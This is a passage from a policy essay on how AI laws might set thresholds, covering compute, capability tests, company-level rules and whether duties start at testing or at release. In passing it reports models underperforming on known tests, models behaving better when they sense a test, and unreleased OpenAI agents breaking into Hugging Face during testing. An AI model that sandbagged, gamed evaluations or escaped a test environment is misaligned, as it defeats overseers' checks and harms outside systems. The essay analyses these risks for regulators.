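A developer can also shift computation from training to inference, which means running the trained model. With more inference compute, a model can try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that relies on repeated attempts. Its survey of existing thresholds finds that every regime counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

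*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. With equal weights, a model with a hundredth of the training compute and a hundred times the inference compute would get the same score. This measure would be hard to put into a statute, because a developer can calculate training compute in advance, but its customers decide how long to run the model. A bank might run the model for ten seconds per question, while a criminal group might run the same model for a week. The developer would have to know about the group's use to tell whether the model was above the limit.

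### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed compute threshold misses efficient models, and it also covers more ordinary models over time as training runs grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) used such trends to forecast how many models different thresholds would cover.

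| Threshold | Date | Central forecast | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 | Epoch AI |

Both forecasts date from the spring of 2025 and assume that training runs keep growing. If more developers do what OpenAI did with GPT-5, the forecasts will be too high. They could also be too low, because Epoch counts a model and its post-trained versions as one, while a law might count each version that a company substantially changes.

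An office like the EU's, with 36 people evaluating models, could not study 165 models in much depth. Kumar and Manning therefore also examined a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year. But a model can fall below this threshold without becoming any safer, as it can under the Bletchley Declaration's moving comparison. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold each year, a record-sized model would fall below the threshold about 17 months after its release.

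Regulators could instead lower the compute threshold and make the first duty very light. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a safety margin because post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. To cover models that can match what 10^26 FLOP of training achieves, a law might set its threshold thirty times lower, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It could require a short notice and a standard set of tests, and reserve audits for models with worrying results. Developers would probably have to send notices for hundreds of models, which would be hard to justify if each notice required a legal department rather than an afternoon's work.

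Treaty drafters haven't agreed on a compute limit either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a set limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year, the strictest limit would permit about the same abilities in three years as the loosest does today.

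### Thresholds based on tests

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, so it avoids this arithmetic. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such thresholds, and the versions they published in 2025 divide up the same danger differently.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves itself. A model was High in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promised adequate safeguards before deploying a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

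Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had a similar first level for weapons, which applied to models that could significantly help people with, for example, a science degree. The next level covered help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. The policy also had thresholds for automating AI research but no formal threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic only committed to investigating. A model that was excellent at breaking into computers but poor at biology could therefore have triggered OpenAI's safeguards without triggering Anthropic's.

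Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their biological thresholds in much the same way. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for ChatGPT Agent two months later. Each acted because it couldn't rule out that its model had reached the threshold, though neither had established that it had. A statute would have to say whether a regulator must prove that a model can help a novice make a weapon, or the developer must prove that it can't. That choice matters more than the wording of the threshold, because few models will ever qualify under the first standard, while most of the leading ones might under the second.

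Anthropic's policy also used compute to decide when to test. The company committed to a full assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Testing every small update would take too much work, so even a rule based on capability needs an easily measured trigger for new tests.

Most benchmarks Ho and colleagues studied became too easy within a few years or even months. Once every leading model scores near 100 percent, a test can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. A harder test solves this for a while, but a legal threshold written as a score on the old one would by then cover almost every model. Ho and colleagues' common scale could help a regulator compare old and new tests, but it reduces each model to one number, and a model's average ability is a poor guide to its skill with pathogens.

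Pistillo and colleagues add that test results change with small differences in the wording of a question, and that test questions sometimes end up in the training data. No standard method exists, so two competent evaluators can disagree about the same model. Proving that a model lacks an ability is even harder, because someone may later find a better way to draw it out. A developer could also train its model to do badly on a known test of dangerous skills.

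A model might do this without anyone intending it. The written reasoning of some recent models includes remarks that a task looks like a test. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but this can add risk, because the most realistic test of whether an agent will attack real computers gives it access to them.

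### Waiting for harm, or regulating the company

A rule that applies only after harm has occurred comes too late to prevent the first disaster. If the threshold is fifty deaths, a regulator learns nothing from ten near misses unless companies must report those too. Liability gives a developer some reason to be careful, but less if the company couldn't pay for the damage.

Some laws refer to harm that a developer could foresee, which lets a regulator act earlier. But someone then has to decide what was foreseeable, and the evidence will be test results and training compute. Pistillo and colleagues expect courts to use compute this way in negligence cases, since a developer that trains a larger model can expect it to be capable of greater harm.

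*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that the law should regulate the company as a whole, choosing companies by something like their total spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from how well a company guards its systems, what it does with unreleased models, and whether managers act on warnings from staff, rather than from the properties of one model. A rule for the company could cover all of this, and it would not need rewriting whenever developers found a new way to train models. It would also exempt small start-ups.

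GPT-5 is good evidence for their argument. It used less training compute than its predecessor, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing costs for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A threshold of, say, $1 billion a year in such spending would have covered OpenAI in both years, whichever model it released. The American state laws, by contrast, would place no obligations on a very rich company whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations.

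Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would miss dangerous AI outside large companies unless other rules caught it. At the prices MIRI uses, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, reaching the same ability would cost about $460,000 three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Many little-known firms could afford that. Someone could also steal a model or modify one that its developer has published.

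Companies might also rearrange their spending, for example by moving research to a separate firm, so the law would have to count spending by affiliates and probably close partners. A large retailer that spends heavily on recommendation software could meet the threshold without building anything dangerous. These are ordinary drafting problems, similar to ones in tax and banking law. Small developers are a more serious problem, but large companies will usually reach a new ability first, so a rule covering large companies gives governments perhaps two or three years to prepare before others catch up.

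### An attack before release

OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and had not released them. A law whose duties begin at release would not have covered the test, however low its compute threshold.

"Deployment" can mean several things, and the rules described in earlier sections would have treated the test differently. The table compares the wording of these rules, including any not in force that month.

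| Rule | Where it draws the line | The July test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market, with some duties beforehand if the company plans to sell it there | Arguable, and dependent on OpenAI's plans for the model |
| Current laws of California, New York and Illinois | Giving a model to a third party; large developers must also assess internal use | Not deployment, though the rules on internal risks might apply |
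| New York's first version | Any use, including internal use, except developing or testing models | Not deployment, because of the exception |
| Council of Europe convention | Making a system available, unless testing may interfere with human rights | Possibly covered, if the agents could reach private data |
| Call for Control | Mandatory testing before deployment | The leaders would require such tests, but don't say how to run them safely |
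| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal before the test began, if the model was above the limit |

New York's first version counted internal use as deployment, but it would still have excluded this case because it exempted testing. The drafters had a sensible reason for the exemption, since a developer that must prove a model safe before testing it can never test it. The law's separate rule on reporting incidents could have helped only after the agents had escaped.

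Drafters could instead make the duties depend on what a model can reach. A developer would then need safeguards before it let a capable model run programs on a computer with any route to the outside world, whether for a test, for its own accounting or for a customer. The rule would be stricter about a tester who gives the model hacking tools and a network connection than about an employee who uses it to sort invoices offline. This seems to match the danger better than a rule based on who the user works for.

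A developer may sincerely but wrongly believe that its test environment is sealed. If the duty applies only where there is a route out, that developer will conclude that it has no duty. The law would therefore have to require the seal itself, with an independent check of the test environment, a person who can stop the test at once, and a quick report if anything gets through. These duties could apply whenever a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities with its safeguards off.

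OpenAI's April 2025 framework shows how easily drafters can miss the development stage. It required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. A model rated High in cybersecurity, and so already able to automate serious attacks, needed them only by the time it was deployed, which could be after months of testing.

The example model takes 65 days to train. If the developer then tests it for two months and uses it internally for six before selling it, a rule that starts at release would leave the model outside the law for more than ten months, including the period when the developer knows least about what it can do. A rule based on access would apply from the first test with tools, or earlier if the developer let the model practise with tools during training. An inspector could check when that access began from the developer's network records, without estimating training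 compute.
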